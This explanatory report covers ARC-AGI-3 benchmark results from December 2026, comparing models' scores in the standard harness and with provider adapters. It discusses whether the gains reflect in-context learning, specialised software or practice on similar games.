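ARC Prize released its latest results on 4 December, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores of three recent models. The table also includes earlier scores for comparison, including Claude Opus 5's from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

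| Model | Results from | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scores highest in the standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model to reach 100% with the provider adapter.

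Systems with more elaborate software had reached similar scores earlier. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had already happened in the game, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 99% on the public games this way in July, but those games are easier and developers can study them. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system had raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

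Small systems have improved as well. ARC Prize runs a competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, and its entries must run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%.

### Learning, software or practice

The rise from 0.5% to 81.2% in the standard harness probably came mostly from the models rather than from better software, because the harness is meant to give every model the same minimal help. A company could still run extra tools behind its own interface, where ARC Prize can't see them.

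The effect of memory is also evidence that Astra learned in context during play. Preserving its earlier work raised its score by 36 points at maximum effort. This should have made little difference if Astra had won by applying fixed habits to whatever was on the screen.

Scores achieved with more specialised software are harder to interpret, because people may have built a strategy into the software. In an early test, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. Opus could evidently read the grid and use the controls, but the harness suited only some games.

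Practice on similar games is the hardest explanation to rule out. ARC Prize's technical paper describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. On one of them, Gemini 3 used ARC's scheme for matching numbers to colours, although the prompt contained neither the scheme nor the test's name.

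Practice could have taught a model useful habits, such as trying each key once and looking for a pattern to copy, but not the rules of each unpublished game, because ARC Prize deliberately made those games different from the public ones. People who have played video games have such habits too. But a model that acquired them from thousands of similar grid games might do much worse in an unfamiliar office or laboratory.

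*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on an open Qwen model that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. During a game, the system learned only from its context and from files where it recorded confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. Frieder didn't train it on the test games, but one submission used weights trained by reinforcement learning on recordings of the system's earlier work.

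ARC-AGI-3 can't show how far this learning extends beyond such games. In its games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and there is always a definite goal, which the player has to find. ARC Prize plans to release its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.
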